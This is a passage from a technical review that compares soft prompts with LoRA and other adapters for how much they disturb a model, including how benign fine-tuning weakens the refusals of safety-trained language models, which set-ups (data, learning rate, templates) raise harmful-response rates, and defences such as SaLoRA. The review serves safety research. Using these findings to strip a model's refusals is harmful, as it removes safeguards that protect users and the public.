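For a picture question $x$, the comparison was therefore between the original model, $f_W(x)$, and the model with LoRA attached, $f_{W+\Delta W}(x)$. Finding out which method disturbs a model more would require comparing $f_{W+\Delta W}(x)$ with the output of the original model given a soft prompt $P$, which is $f_W([P;x])$ or the equivalent with $P$ placed between the image and the question.

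| State during the NaturalBench test | Soft prompt | LoRA, rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Attached | Not reported | 35% loss |
| Detached | No loss, by construction | No loss, by construction, unless merged |

A developer can detach an unmerged LoRA too. In *From Weights to Activations*, a position paper on ways of adapting models, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) rate the two methods the same on this point and call LoRA "fully reversible". They also give both the same middling rating for specificity, meaning how well a method changes one behaviour without affecting others. They describe these ratings, which are judgements based on earlier studies, as indicative.

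Soft prompts do have the practical advantage of being easier to switch on and off. The Carnegie Mellon and Apple team stored the trained vectors as extra rows in the model's embedding table and gave each one a placeholder token. The soft prompt applies only to requests that contain its placeholders. Other requests get the original model, and the serving software needs no changes. Each soft prompt's file was 18 to 50 kilobytes, compared with 666 megabytes for the rank-64 LoRA. A company with hundreds of narrow tasks might reasonably choose soft prompts for this reason alone.

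Switching a soft prompt on and off works only if something decides, for each request, whether to attach it. That is easy when an application sends every aerial photograph through one channel and every general question through another. It is much harder in a chat, where someone may ask a bank's assistant about a loan and then ask for help committing fraud. The soft prompt will normally be attached for both requests, and Taraghi and colleagues tested safety with it attached.

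#### How much LoRA forgets

The 35% loss also came from a large LoRA. At rank 64 on all seven matrices, it has about 100 times as many parameters as the rank-4 LoRA on query and value matrices described earlier, and Taraghi and colleagues went no higher than rank 16. NaturalBench counts a group of linked questions as correct only if the model gets all of them right, so a moderate increase in errors can lower the score sharply.

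The team found almost no forgetting on a different test with a small LoRA. They trained a LoRA of rank 4 on one collection and tested whether the model could still locate an object from a description such as "the man on the left". Accuracy changed by an average of 0.01 points over eight sets of these questions. This result isn't fully comparable to the NaturalBench losses, because locating objects is close to what the LoRA had trained on. The researchers concluded that the risk of forgetting grows with a LoRA's rank, and that not every LoRA causes it.

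The lower ranks learned less, however. Rank 4 reached 12.1 mAP, so choosing it to protect the model's other abilities would lose about two points of detection accuracy. The amount of forgetting may also depend on how long the LoRA trained, which the paper reports inconsistently. One appendix describes 30 passes through the data with 32 examples per update, and another describes 70 updates with two examples each.

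### Losses with the soft prompt attached

*Your Model Already Knows* also tests soft prompts in use, and some of its results go against the view that they disturb a model little. On a set of photographs of rarer everyday objects, the untrained model scored 22.4 mAP. One virtual token raised this to 25.7, but three lowered it to 20.7. On one of the 20 specialised collections, a prompt of eight virtual tokens cut the score from 27.6 to 5.9. In both declines, the soft prompt damaged the skill it was supposed to improve, even though the model's weights did not change.

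The team advises developers to try several lengths and always include a run with no soft prompt. This approach worked less well on another model, Gemma-4-12B. The team chose the settings for each collection by holding back some of the ten labelled examples, and the chosen soft prompts did much better than the original model on those examples. On the test images, however, three of the eight soft prompts that could be compared did worse than the original model.

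#### Overriding a robot's existing skill

The clearest case of disturbance involved π0.5, a robot model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The researchers gave it ten demonstrations of each of three simulated kitchen tasks. A soft prompt at the language input alone failed, so they added more virtual tokens at the input of the part that produces the movements. The table shows how often the robot succeeded.

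| Method | Moving an object to a cabinet | Turning on a tap | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.0% | 5.0% | 30.0% |
| Soft prompt | 23.3% | 31.7% | 21.7% |
| Soft prompt, stopped early | not run | not run | 45.0% |
| LoRA, language part only | 23.3% | 21.7% | 66.7% |
| LoRA, both parts | 26.7% | 26.7% | 78.3% |

The soft prompt did about as well as LoRA when the robot could hardly do the task beforehand. If the robot already had some skill, the soft prompt made it worse, while LoRA made it much better. The soft prompt still fitted the ten demonstrations as closely as it had on the other tasks, so it had not failed to learn. Stopping the training after 750 of the 2,000 steps turned the drop in performance into a gain, but a much smaller one than LoRA's.

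The researchers think a soft prompt acts as an "override", a single fixed change to the input that shifts the model's behaviour everywhere, whereas LoRA can make corrections in particular layers and leave the rest of the computation alone. Lester and colleagues argued nearly the opposite. The researchers did not test their explanation separately. With only 60 trials per method on each task, chance could explain the smaller differences in the table, but not the gap between 21.7% and 78.3%.

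Opening a drawer with a robot is very different from refusing a request in a chat, but in both cases a soft prompt fitted to a small set of examples replaces part of a useful behaviour the model already had. Instruction-tuned models have many such behaviours, so results on tasks that a model does badly may make soft prompts look safer than they would be in a chat assistant.

### Learning to write secure code

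Soft prompts have also worked better than adapters for training a model to write safer programs. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, trained eight code-writing models on about 140,000 pieces of Python code that had passed security checks. They then asked each model to write programs of a kind that often has security flaws, such as ones that build a database query from a user's input. A program counted as a success if it compiled and automatic scanners found no flaw in it. The table gives the results for CodeGen2 16B, the largest model.

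| Method | Programs that compiled and passed the security checks |
|---|---|
| No further training | 67.28% |
| Prompt tuning | 80.86% |
| Prefix-tuning | 79.22% |
| P-tuning | 77.37% |
| IA³ | 74.69% |
| LoRA | 74.49% |

Prompt tuning came first on seven of the eight models and a close second to prefix-tuning on the other. In PEFT-Bench, by contrast, prompt tuning often learned almost nothing, so the ranking of the methods can change with the task and the settings.

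It is weaker evidence about disturbance. The models were trained on secure code and then tested on secure code, so the scores show how well each method taught a new habit, but not which method preserved old ones. The test also counted any program that compiled and had no security flaw as a success, even if it didn't do what was requested.

Prompt tuning's advantage also depended on temperature, a setting for how much chance enters into the choice of each token. Lee and colleagues generated code at six temperatures. At temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, prompt tuning scored below the untrained model on six of the eight models, while LoRA scored above it on six. Prompt tuning's lead came from the higher temperatures. The paper's figures for the separate temperatures don't match its totals. For CodeGen2 16B, they average 71.4% for prompt tuning and 62.3% for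 both LoRA and the untrained model. Prompt tuning stays ahead, but the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

The earlier *Astraios* (2024) found the opposite. Full fine-tuning and LoRA produced more secure code than the other methods, and P-tuning seemed more likely to produce insecure programs. Results on code security therefore don't consistently favour either kind of method.

### Soft prompts and LoRA as memories

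*Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (Dorovatas, Kalaj and Aljundi, 2026) compares soft prompts with LoRA adapters in a system that learns from one mathematics problem at a time. The model attempts each problem eight times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. Ten training steps then make that answer more likely. The system leaves the original weights unchanged and saves what it has learned from each problem as a separate "memory", either a soft prompt of 20 virtual tokens or a rank-16 LoRA.

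The researchers first looked for the memories that helped most across a whole competition paper. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved with the best memories, averaged over three repeats.

| Model and test | No memory | Soft prompt | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, AMC23 | 20.0 | 32.5 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, AIME24 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, AMC23 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 62.5 |
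| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, AIME24 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

The soft prompts scored higher in every comparison while using about 500 times fewer parameters. But AMC23 has 40 problems and AIME24 has 30, so in three of the four rows the lead is a single problem.

In the full system, the model receives problems one after another, and the software picks the stored memory that seems most relevant to each. Soft prompts raised Qwen's score on AMC23 from 50% to between 56% and 62.5%, depending on how the software searched, while LoRA memories brought no improvement. Dorovatas and colleagues traced LoRA's failure to the search. On AMC23, the software picked one of the same three memories about 72% of the time. One of them did not change the model's score, one helped with a single problem and one did harm. The soft prompts were easier to search because each began as the embeddings of its own problem and stayed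 in the same space. LoRA did worse here mainly because the system chose the wrong memories, so the result is not evidence that LoRA disturbs a model more.

Even the most helpful soft prompts made some right answers wrong. Dorovatas and colleagues took the five that helped most on AMC23 and looked at the answers that changed between right and wrong when a soft prompt was attached. For Qwen, 18.5% of these changes were from right to wrong, and for Llama 21.6% were. To limit the harm, the system answers each problem with and without the memory, and another model picks the better answer when the two differ. This safeguard works with any detachable memory. The researchers give no matching figure for LoRA, so the soft prompts' errors can't be compared with an adapter's.

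## The case that data and templates matter more than the method

Some researchers think that almost any further training can weaken a model's refusals, and that the training examples, the learning rate and the chat template determine how far. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, say experiments have shown that training for new abilities "inevitably compromises safety", and their theory relates the loss partly to properties of the data. If this is right, choosing between a soft prompt and an adapter has only a minor influence on how much of a model's existing behaviour survives, whereas the arguments so far assume that this choice largely decides it.

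### A tie between LoRA and prefix-tuning

This view goes back to a 2023 comparison by Qi and colleagues in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 everyday requests with answers from an OpenAI model. They first removed 1,902 safety-related examples to imitate a developer who takes no precautions with the data. They compared full fine-tuning, LoRA, prefix-tuning and LLaMA-Adapter. Despite its name, LLaMA-Adapter resembles prefix-tuning. It adds trained vectors to attention layers through a gate that starts at zero.

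GPT-4 graded each model's answers to 330 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that received a 5, the most harmful grade. Batch size is the number of examples used in each update.

| Method | Learning rate | Batch size | Most harmful grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 0.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00002 | 128 | 16.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00002 | 16 | 23.6% |
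| Full fine-tuning | 0.00005 | 16 | 46.4% |
| LoRA | 0.0001 | 16 | 25.2% |
| Prefix-tuning | 0.01 | 16 | 24.8% |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 0.01 | 16 | 26.4% |

Prefix-tuning was no worse than LoRA here. The difference of 0.4 points comes to a single response out of 330.

Most of the gap that makes all three parameter-efficient methods look worse than full fine-tuning comes from full fine-tuning's larger recommended batch size. Taraghi and colleagues cite the comparison as a sign that such methods may disrupt safety more. When Qi and colleagues cut the batch size to 16 for full fine-tuning as well, giving eight times as many updates in one pass through the data, the rate rose to 23.6%. Modestly increasing the learning rate then nearly doubled that figure. Qi and colleagues suggest that larger and less stable updates push the model further from its safety training. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning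 On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a selected set of harmless examples, where harmfulness climbed once the learning rate passed 0.00005 and then levelled off.

The method can still matter in other conditions, since training on harmful data raised the rate to 80.6% with LoRA but only 42.4% with prefix-tuning. Qi and colleagues also didn't test soft prompts added only at the input, which did worst in Taraghi and colleagues' comparison.

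### What LoRA changes inside the model

In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) trained the same Llama model on Alpaca with LoRA and investigated why it became less safe. They tested it on part of AdvBench, a set of 520 direct harmful requests, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses. The original model gave no harmful responses. After training, 23.7% of responses were harmful at rank 16 and 31.7% at rank 32.

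To see what had changed, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, on each layer of the original model. The probes were trained to tell harmful requests with safe responses apart from harmless exchanges. When the same probes were applied to the LoRA-tuned model, accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer. Li and colleagues conclude that LoRA changes how the model represents harmful requests, so that whatever normally triggers a refusal no longer responds to them.

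They also offer a mathematical reason why harmless data could do this. Let $W_S$ be the part of a weight matrix that responds most to harmful requests, $X$ the layer's inputs on harmless training text, and $D$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for a change to the weights is $G=DX^{\top}$, so

$$\lVert W_S\,G^{\top}\rVert=\lVert W_S X D^{\top}\rVert\;\ge\;\sigma_{\min}(D)\,\lVert W_S X\rVert$$

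where $\sigma_{\min}(D)$ is the smallest singular value of $D$, the least by which $D$ can stretch a vector. If harmless text also activates the safety part of the weights, $W_SX$ is not zero, and the update will generally disturb that part. The bound is weak when $\sigma_{\min}(D)$ is close to zero, and it applies only to changes in weights, so it gives no prediction for soft prompts.

A drop in probe accuracy doesn't prove the model has lost the distinction, because the information may have moved to a form the old probe can't detect. Li and colleagues' remedy provides better evidence. They used about 300 harmful requests with safe responses to estimate the directions the original model uses for such material, then blocked LoRA's corrections along those directions. The harmful rate fell from 23.7% to 3.5% at rank 16, and probe accuracy stayed close to its original level. Their method also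 changes LoRA's starting values, but the result fits their diagnosis well.

LoRA clearly can disturb a model's safeguards, which is a problem for Taraghi and colleagues' suggestion that adapters leave them largely untouched. But Li and colleagues did not run the same probes on a model with a soft prompt, so their experiment can't show which method disturbs the safeguards more.

### Why LoRA helped in one study and did harm in another

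Taraghi and colleagues found that LoRA raised safety slightly on average, though the gain just missed statistical significance. Li and colleagues found that it lowered safety on all four models they tried. Both teams used the same version of Mistral, so we can compare their set-ups directly.

| | Taraghi and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 |
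| Unsafe responses before training | 44.8% | 47.8% |
| After LoRA | Often fewer | 82.5% at rank 16, 71.7% at rank 32 |
| Training data | UltraFeedback or UltraChat | Alpaca |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 or 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| LoRA rank | 4, with tests of 8 and 16 | 16 or 32 |
| Harmful requests | HEx-PHI | Part of AdvBench |
| Judge | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |

The original model can't explain the difference for Mistral, which started at about the same level in both studies. It may explain some of the difference in the averages, because Li and colleagues' two Llama 2 models began with no harmful responses, so their safety could only get worse. Rank is also unlikely to be the cause, because Taraghi and colleagues saw their largest average gain at rank 16.

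The studies also used different judges, which can disagree about the same response. This probably isn't the main reason their results differ, because each result has held up under a second judge. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 as judge and a different set of requests, and got 25.2% for LoRA on Alpaca, close to the 23.7% that Li and colleagues got for the same Llama model. A check with GPT-4.1 largely confirmed the low unsafe rates of Taraghi and colleagues' LoRA models.

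A high learning rate may have contributed. However, Li and colleagues' rate was between the two that Taraghi and colleagues used, and the higher one, 0.001, did not significantly reduce safety overall.

#### The content of the training examples

The most likely remaining cause is the training data. Alpaca's answers come from an older OpenAI model and are worse than what a modern assistant would produce. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on Llama-2-7b-Chat with AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. The model won 82.9% of comparisons before this training. After training on Alpaca, it won 26.5% with LoRA and 26.3% with full fine-tuning. After training on a version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4, it won 70.7% and 74.0%. Changing the data therefore shifted the win rate by more than 40 points,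 compared with a few points at most for changing the method. UltraFeedback's training answers were selected for quality, so they probably move a model much less from its earlier training.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested the role of content more directly in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They used LoRA to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 14,624 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly, a set of requests and answers written by people. The learning rate was 0.00002, the lower of the two rates Taraghi and colleagues used. Both models complied with many more harmful requests after training on either dataset, so a low learning rate alone did not protect them.

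Fraser and colleagues then kept the questions and the LoRA set-up but replaced the answers with ones the Llama model had written itself. After training on these, the model complied with far fewer harmful requests than after training on the original answers. With Dolly's questions, safety improved after the first pass, then fell slightly below its starting level. If LoRA's mechanics were the main cause, the model's own answers should have done about as much damage as the originals. They conclude that the loss of safety depends on how new the content is to the model.

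Their experiment has two weaknesses. They describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to versions without instruction tuning. If they used those versions, some of the extra compliance may just be the models learning to answer requests. Their scores also varied a lot between runs. After four passes through Dolly, Llama models that differed only in their random seed complied with 73% to 82% of the harmful requests. With that much variation, a gap of a few points between methods, such as those in Qi and colleagues' comparison, is weak evidence of a real difference.

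The requests in the training data matter as well as the answers. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that rewrote the requests in 100 harmless Alpaca examples at four levels. The original model refused more of them at each level, from 6% at the mildest to 88% at the strongest. The answers, the number of examples and the amount of training stayed the same. Training on the mildest rewrites raised the model's harm score only slightly, from 1.01 to 1.07, while training on the strongest raised it to 2.03. Apparently, each harmless answer to a request the model tends to refuse trains it to refuse a little less.

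This would help explain why harmless datasets differ so much in their effects. When Li and colleagues used rank-16 LoRA to train the Llama model on commonsense questions instead of Alpaca, 7.8% of its responses were harmful, a third of the earlier rate. But narrow data does not guarantee safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B.

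### Changing the template between training and use

A developer can also preserve refusals by changing the text around each request. Many developers put a safety prompt in the system message, such as an instruction to be helpful "while being safe". Lyu and colleagues found that it is a mistake to train with the same message that users' requests will later carry.

They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on GSM8K with and without Meta's recommended safety prompt, and tested each model both ways. The safety test had 400 requests for help with malware, illegal drugs, phishing and disinformation. The table shows the share of responses that GPT-4 gave its most harmful grade, averaged over three runs for the trained models.

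| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in use | Harmful responses | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No | 2.8% | 20.3% |
| No training | Yes | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| No | No | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| No | Yes | 1.1% | 30.0% |

Training without the safety prompt and restoring it afterwards kept nearly all of the model's refusals but lowered its mathematics score by 3.5 points. Training with the safety prompt gave the worst result, even though the prompt was still present during the harmful requests. Adding the prompt only after training also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it cut harmful responses from 27.0% to 4.5%.

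Lyu and colleagues suspect that a model learns to comply with requests in the format it trains on, so a harmful request in that format is more likely to get an answer. If so, a safety prompt that accompanies thousands of solved mathematics problems would become part of the format. The researchers acknowledge that they don't fully understand why a different template works so well.

Other wording in the template also had a large effect. Qi and colleagues used Alpaca's standard introduction, an instruction to write a response that completes the request. When Lyu and colleagues trained and tested their mathematics model with this introduction inside the chat template, the model gave harmful responses 46.4% of the time, compared with 11.0% with the plain template. The introduction may partly explain Qi and colleagues' high figures for every method.

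Adding examples of refusals to the training data also helps, but less reliably. Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 requests that begin like a mathematics problem and end by asking for something harmful. The model complied with 38% of them when the safety prompt was present in both training and use. Mixing about 2,500 refusals of direct harmful requests into the training data lowered this to 12%. Leaving the safety prompt out of training but keeping it in use lowered it to 5%, without any extra data.

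Lyu and colleagues did not test soft prompts, but their finding suggests that soft prompts may have a disadvantage. A soft prompt is a fixed part of the input in both training and use. A developer can change the system message between the two stages but can't remove the soft prompt without losing the new skill. Every harmful request therefore follows the same vectors that preceded thousands of harmless requests the model learned to answer. An adapter is also present at both stages, but it adds nothing to the input that could mark the training format. Whether this makes soft prompts less safe is an open question.

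### The reply from the largest comparison

In Taraghi and colleagues' comparison, the method and the original model significantly affected safety, but the data, number of epochs and learning rate did not. They also report that the methods ranked similarly when they switched to programming data, and that soft prompts again caused the largest losses. This is good evidence that the method matters within the range they tested.

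But that range was narrow, and neither of their conversational datasets resembles Alpaca. CodeAlpaca, their programming set, comes from the same OpenAI model as Alpaca, and training on it significantly lowered safety overall. The researchers also left 29 models out of the learning-rate result. Ten failed to produce usable output, mostly after training at the high rate or with particular combinations of method and data, and the other 19 had lost much of their conversational ability. The researchers note that the worst damage may therefore be greater than their figures show.

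Even so, data and templates can't fully explain the gap of about 20 points between LoRA and P-tuning, because Taraghi and colleagues used the same examples and the same chat template for both.

The learning rate could explain the difference between the two results, because a rate that suits one method may not suit another. Qi and colleagues used the recommended rate for each method, 0.0001 for LoRA and 0.01 for prefix-tuning, and the two methods tied. Taraghi and colleagues used the same rate for every method, so their soft prompts trained at rates 10 to 500 times lower than Qi and colleagues' prefixes. At the lowest rate, the virtual tokens may have barely moved from their random starting vectors, which may have caused much of the damage.

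## Whether the damage comes from where training starts

Attaching LoRA or IA³ leaves a model's responses exactly the same until the first training update. A random soft prompt puts 20 vectors unlike those of any word in front of every request, including harmful ones, so it can change the model's responses before training begins. Training then has to undo this change as well as teach the new task. If the learning rate is too low for that, the finished soft prompt will still be close to its random starting values, and a safety test will detect damage that has little to do with what the model learned.

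This explanation for the gap between soft prompts and adapters is the easiest to test, since anyone can attach an untrained soft prompt and count the refusals. Taraghi and colleagues report no such test, so for now the evidence is their settings, some arithmetic and a few experiments on other models.

### The default starting vectors

Taraghi and colleagues kept the default settings of Hugging Face's PEFT library for the soft-prompt methods. According to Hugging Face's *Prompt tuning* page, prompt tuning starts from random values by default, but a developer can choose to start from the embeddings of a written text. A newer *Prompt tuning* page in the documentation includes a third option, the embeddings of tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. According to that page, fully random vectors "may fall outside of embedding manifold", the region where the embeddings of real tokens lie.

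The random vectors are also large. The library keeps them in a standard PyTorch embedding table, which PyTorch fills with random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A vector of 4,096 such numbers has a length of about $\sqrt{4096}=64$. Developers commonly initialize a language model's word embeddings with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Trained values vary by model, but if they stay near that size, a word's embedding has a length of about 1.3, and a default virtual token is about 50 times as long.

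P-tuning starts with smaller vectors, because the random numbers first pass through the auxiliary network. The printout in *Trainer is not saving all layers when fine-tuning Llama with P-Tuning* shows three linear layers, with a step after each of the first two that sets negative numbers to zero. With PyTorch's default weights, each linear layer cuts the average squared entry to about a third, and each of the other steps halves it:

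$$1\times\tfrac13\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac13\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac13=\tfrac{1}{108},\qquad \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{108}}\approx 0.1$$

A P-tuning vector therefore starts at about a tenth the length of a prompt-tuning vector, though it may still be several times the length of a word's embedding.

A vector's length has little effect in the first attention layer, which responds mainly to direction because Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma all rescale each vector to a standard size before attention. Length matters more in later layers, because each layer adds its result to the vector it received. A small addition barely changes the direction of a very long vector, so a default virtual token probably keeps much of its random direction through many layers.

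A beginner's post on Hugging Face's forum, *Softprompt for Llama generating gibberish output*, may show the effect of a bad start. The user trained eight virtual tokens from a random start on Llama 2 7B Chat, at a learning rate of 0.00005, and got strings of punctuation and word fragments. But the user's code also seems to have paired the inputs with the wrong target tokens, which could have caused the same output.

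### In front of the chat template

The library puts the virtual tokens at the front of the input. In another forum thread, *Relation between PEFT model and a regular model with prompt*, a user put 16 virtual tokens before a single real token and found the real token's vector in 17th place. With 20 virtual tokens, the marker that opens a chat moves from position 1 to position 21.

Normally the opening marker can attend only to itself, so the model computes the same vectors for it in every conversation. With a soft prompt in front, the marker also attends to the virtual tokens, so its vectors change. This happens even if the virtual tokens are the embeddings of ordinary words.

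The change may matter because of attention sinks. A head's attention weights must add up to one, even when no position is relevant. Many language models put a large share of this attention on the first position, almost regardless of the token there. The value at that position is often small, so the head adds little to the result, which is presumably a behaviour it learned for such cases.

A random vector in first position could attract this attention without having such a small value vector. Heads that normally do almost nothing would then add noise to every later token's vector. Alternatively, the opening marker might remain the sink at position 21, and the soft prompt would do less harm. Which of these happens in a chat model, and whether it affects refusals, is an open question. A developer could test this by placing the same virtual tokens after the opening marker and comparing the results.

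*Your Model Already Knows* found that soft prompts at the front of the input did poorly, which is compatible with this explanation. But the paper attributes the poor results to the prompts' position, because a virtual token at the front has no earlier context to draw on.

### How far training could move the vectors

Lester and colleagues trained their soft prompts at a learning rate of 0.3 for 30,000 updates of 32 examples each. Taraghi and colleagues used rates of 0.00002 and 0.001, which are 15,000 and 300 times lower. The rates aren't directly comparable, because T5's embeddings are on a different scale and Lester and colleagues used a different optimiser, Adafactor. But *Your Model Already Knows* used a version of Adam on a recent model whose embeddings have 4,096 entries, like Llama's. Its rate of 0.005 was still 250 times Taraghi and colleagues' lower rate and five times their higher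 one.

These learning rates roughly limit how far training can move each number. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so one update changes a number by at most about the learning rate $\eta$. Over $T$ updates, the number moves by about $T\eta$ if every update goes in the same direction, or by about $\eta\sqrt{T}$ if the directions are random and the updates partly cancel. Real training falls somewhere between these estimates.

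Taraghi and colleagues give no batch size, so the estimates below assume eight examples per update, or 2,599 updates in one pass through their 20,785 UltraFeedback examples. The estimates also treat Adafactor like Adam, since both rescale gradients. None of the distances are published measurements.

| Prompt tuning run | Learning rate | Updates | Typical size of an entry at the start | Movement if updates partly cancel | Movement if all updates agree |
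|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taraghi and colleagues, one epoch | 0.00002 | 2,599 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Taraghi and colleagues, five epochs | 0.00002 | 12,995 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.26 |
| Taraghi and colleagues, five epochs | 0.001 | 12,995 | 1 | 0.11 | 13 |
| Lester and colleagues | 0.3 | 30,000 | 0.29 | 52 | 9,000 |

At the lower rate, the virtual tokens almost certainly stayed close to their random start. Even if every update over five epochs had pushed in the same direction, no vector could have turned by more than about 15 degrees. The vectors would have moved less with a larger batch, because there would have been fewer updates, or with a learning rate that declined during training, which many developers use. At the higher rate, the vectors could have moved far from their start or stayed fairly close, depending on how consistent the updates were. In Lester and colleagues' experiments, training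 could easily have erased the starting values.

The starting size of a virtual token matters as much as the learning rate. At the lower rate, a token copied from a word, with entries around 0.02, could move up to 13 times its starting size over five epochs. Training could therefore completely replace the word's embedding, even though the same settings barely change the direction of a default random vector.

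*SuperPos-Prompt*, a 2024 paper on better starting points for soft prompts, gives another reason to doubt that the prompts had finished learning. It cites earlier work in which soft prompts took considerably longer to train than full fine-tuning or other parameter-efficient methods, so giving every method the same number of epochs probably left the soft prompts furthest from their best results.

#### Why P-tuning is different

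P-tuning's vectors can move much faster, because each one depends on thousands of weights in the auxiliary network. In the network from the forum printout, 1,024 numbers feed into each entry of the finished vector, and at the start they average about 0.09. If one update raises all the matching weights by 0.00002, the entry changes by

$$1{,}024\times0.09\times0.00002\approx0.002$$

This is about 100 times as far as prompt tuning can move an entry in one update. About 50 updates in the same direction would move it by 0.1, which is its starting size. These large steps may also be why Li and Liang could use a default learning rate of only 0.00005 for prefix-tuning, which they trained through a similar network. They found that training without the network was very sensitive to the learning rate and the starting values.

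The random start should have affected prompt tuning more than P-tuning, because P-tuning's vectors began closer to the size of real embeddings and could move away from their starting values within a fraction of an epoch. But at 20 virtual tokens, P-tuning lowered safety more than twice as much as prompt tuning did. Prompt tuning's losses could come from a soft prompt that stayed near its starting values, while P-tuning's losses more likely come from something the vectors learned or from where they sit.

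### Whether IA³ looked safe because it barely moved

A low learning rate can make adapters look safe and soft prompts look harmful even if neither has learned much. An adapter that has hardly trained leaves the model close to its original behaviour. A randomly initialised soft prompt disturbs the model before training begins, and a low rate keeps the prompt close to that starting point.

IA³ may have benefited from this. Its scaling numbers all start at 1, and by the calculation above, five epochs at the lower rate could move them by at most 0.26, and probably much less. That fits the zeros in its row of the bias results.

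But IA³ did change the models somewhat. It raised safety and significantly changed accuracy on bias questions from two groups, physical appearance and sexual orientation, when the questions didn't include enough information to settle the answer.

The version of IA³ that rescales keys instead of queries is harder to reconcile with the idea, because it lost 8.5 points of accuracy after equally long training at the same rate. The reported p-value for the difference between the two versions is 0.125, the lowest that the test could give with only four pairs, one for each model. All four models must therefore have done worse with the key version.

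If a low learning rate were enough to keep IA³ from changing anything, the key version should have stayed near zero too. Rescaling keys and rescaling queries do nearly the same thing in the basic attention formula, so such a wide gap is surprising. The row of zeros may partly reflect how the researchers processed those results, and it is weak evidence until another team repeats the test. The safety result looks more reliable, because both versions raised the average safety score by about one point.

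### Longer soft prompts

If random vectors cause the damage, a soft prompt with more of them should do more damage. Taraghi and colleagues trained soft prompts of three lengths for five epochs on UltraFeedback at the lower learning rate. The table shows the average changes across the four models, in percentage points.

| Method | Virtual tokens | Safety score | Accuracy on bias questions, deciding information missing | Accuracy on bias questions, deciding information given |
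|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | 20 | −6.3 | −9.4 | −12.5 |
| Prompt tuning | 50 | −8.2 | −26.7 | −13.5 |
| Prompt tuning | 100 | −13.2 | −32.8 | −24.3 |
| P-tuning | 20 | −15.3 | −21.6 | −9.6 |
| P-tuning | 50 | +2.3 | −24.0 | −19.3 |
| P-tuning | 100 | +2.6 | −22.3 | −18.1 |

Prompt tuning fits the explanation well, since every measure got worse as the prompt grew. If virtual and real tokens each receive equal attention and the request has 100 real tokens, the soft prompt's share of attention rises from 17% at 20 virtual tokens to 33% at 50 and 50% at 100. Lester and colleagues found only marginal gains beyond 20 virtual tokens, so the extra vectors may disturb the model more without helping it learn much more.

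The trend is also more consistent than the researchers' significance tests suggest. With only four models, comparisons between individual lengths can't give a p-value below 0.05, whatever the results. But when the deciding information was given, the three lengths had the same order of accuracy in all four models, which gave the maximum score of 1 on a measure of agreement between models.

Some of the apparent harm from longer prompts may come from a difference in filtering. The results for 20 virtual tokens leave out models that could no longer hold a conversation, but the paper mentions no such filtering for 50 and 100, so those averages may include broken models. The trend also can't separate the effect of a random start from the effect of length, because each additional virtual token takes attention from the request even if it started as a real word.

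P-tuning's loss of safety disappeared at 50 and 100 virtual tokens. At those lengths, it did better on safety than IA³, which gained about 1 point in the same training. Taraghi and colleagues note that longer P-tuning prompts "recover average safety", but still conclude that such settings change the size of the effects without reversing the broad pattern. P-tuning's effect on safety did reverse, however. LoRA stayed ahead at every rank they tried, so the results support their advice to prefer LoRA more strongly than the general claim that adapters are safer than soft prompts.

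Although safety recovered with longer P-tuning prompts, accuracy on bias questions with missing information still fell by more than 22 points, about as much as with 20 virtual tokens. The models had still changed a great deal, but Llama Guard 2 did not rate them as less safe. Where training starts does not explain why safety recovered and accuracy did not. The gain in safety could be a side effect of worse answers, because a useless reply to a harmful request also counts as safe.

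### Experiments with other starting points

Several teams have varied the starting vectors directly, though they measured success at a task rather than refusals.

Lester and colleagues compared soft prompts for T5 that started from random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, from the embeddings of tokens drawn from the 5,000 most common, or from the embeddings of the task's possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. If there were too few answers to fill all 100 positions, they used common tokens for the rest. Starting from the answers worked best and starting from random numbers worked worst. The gaps were large on the smaller models but disappeared at 11 billion parameters.

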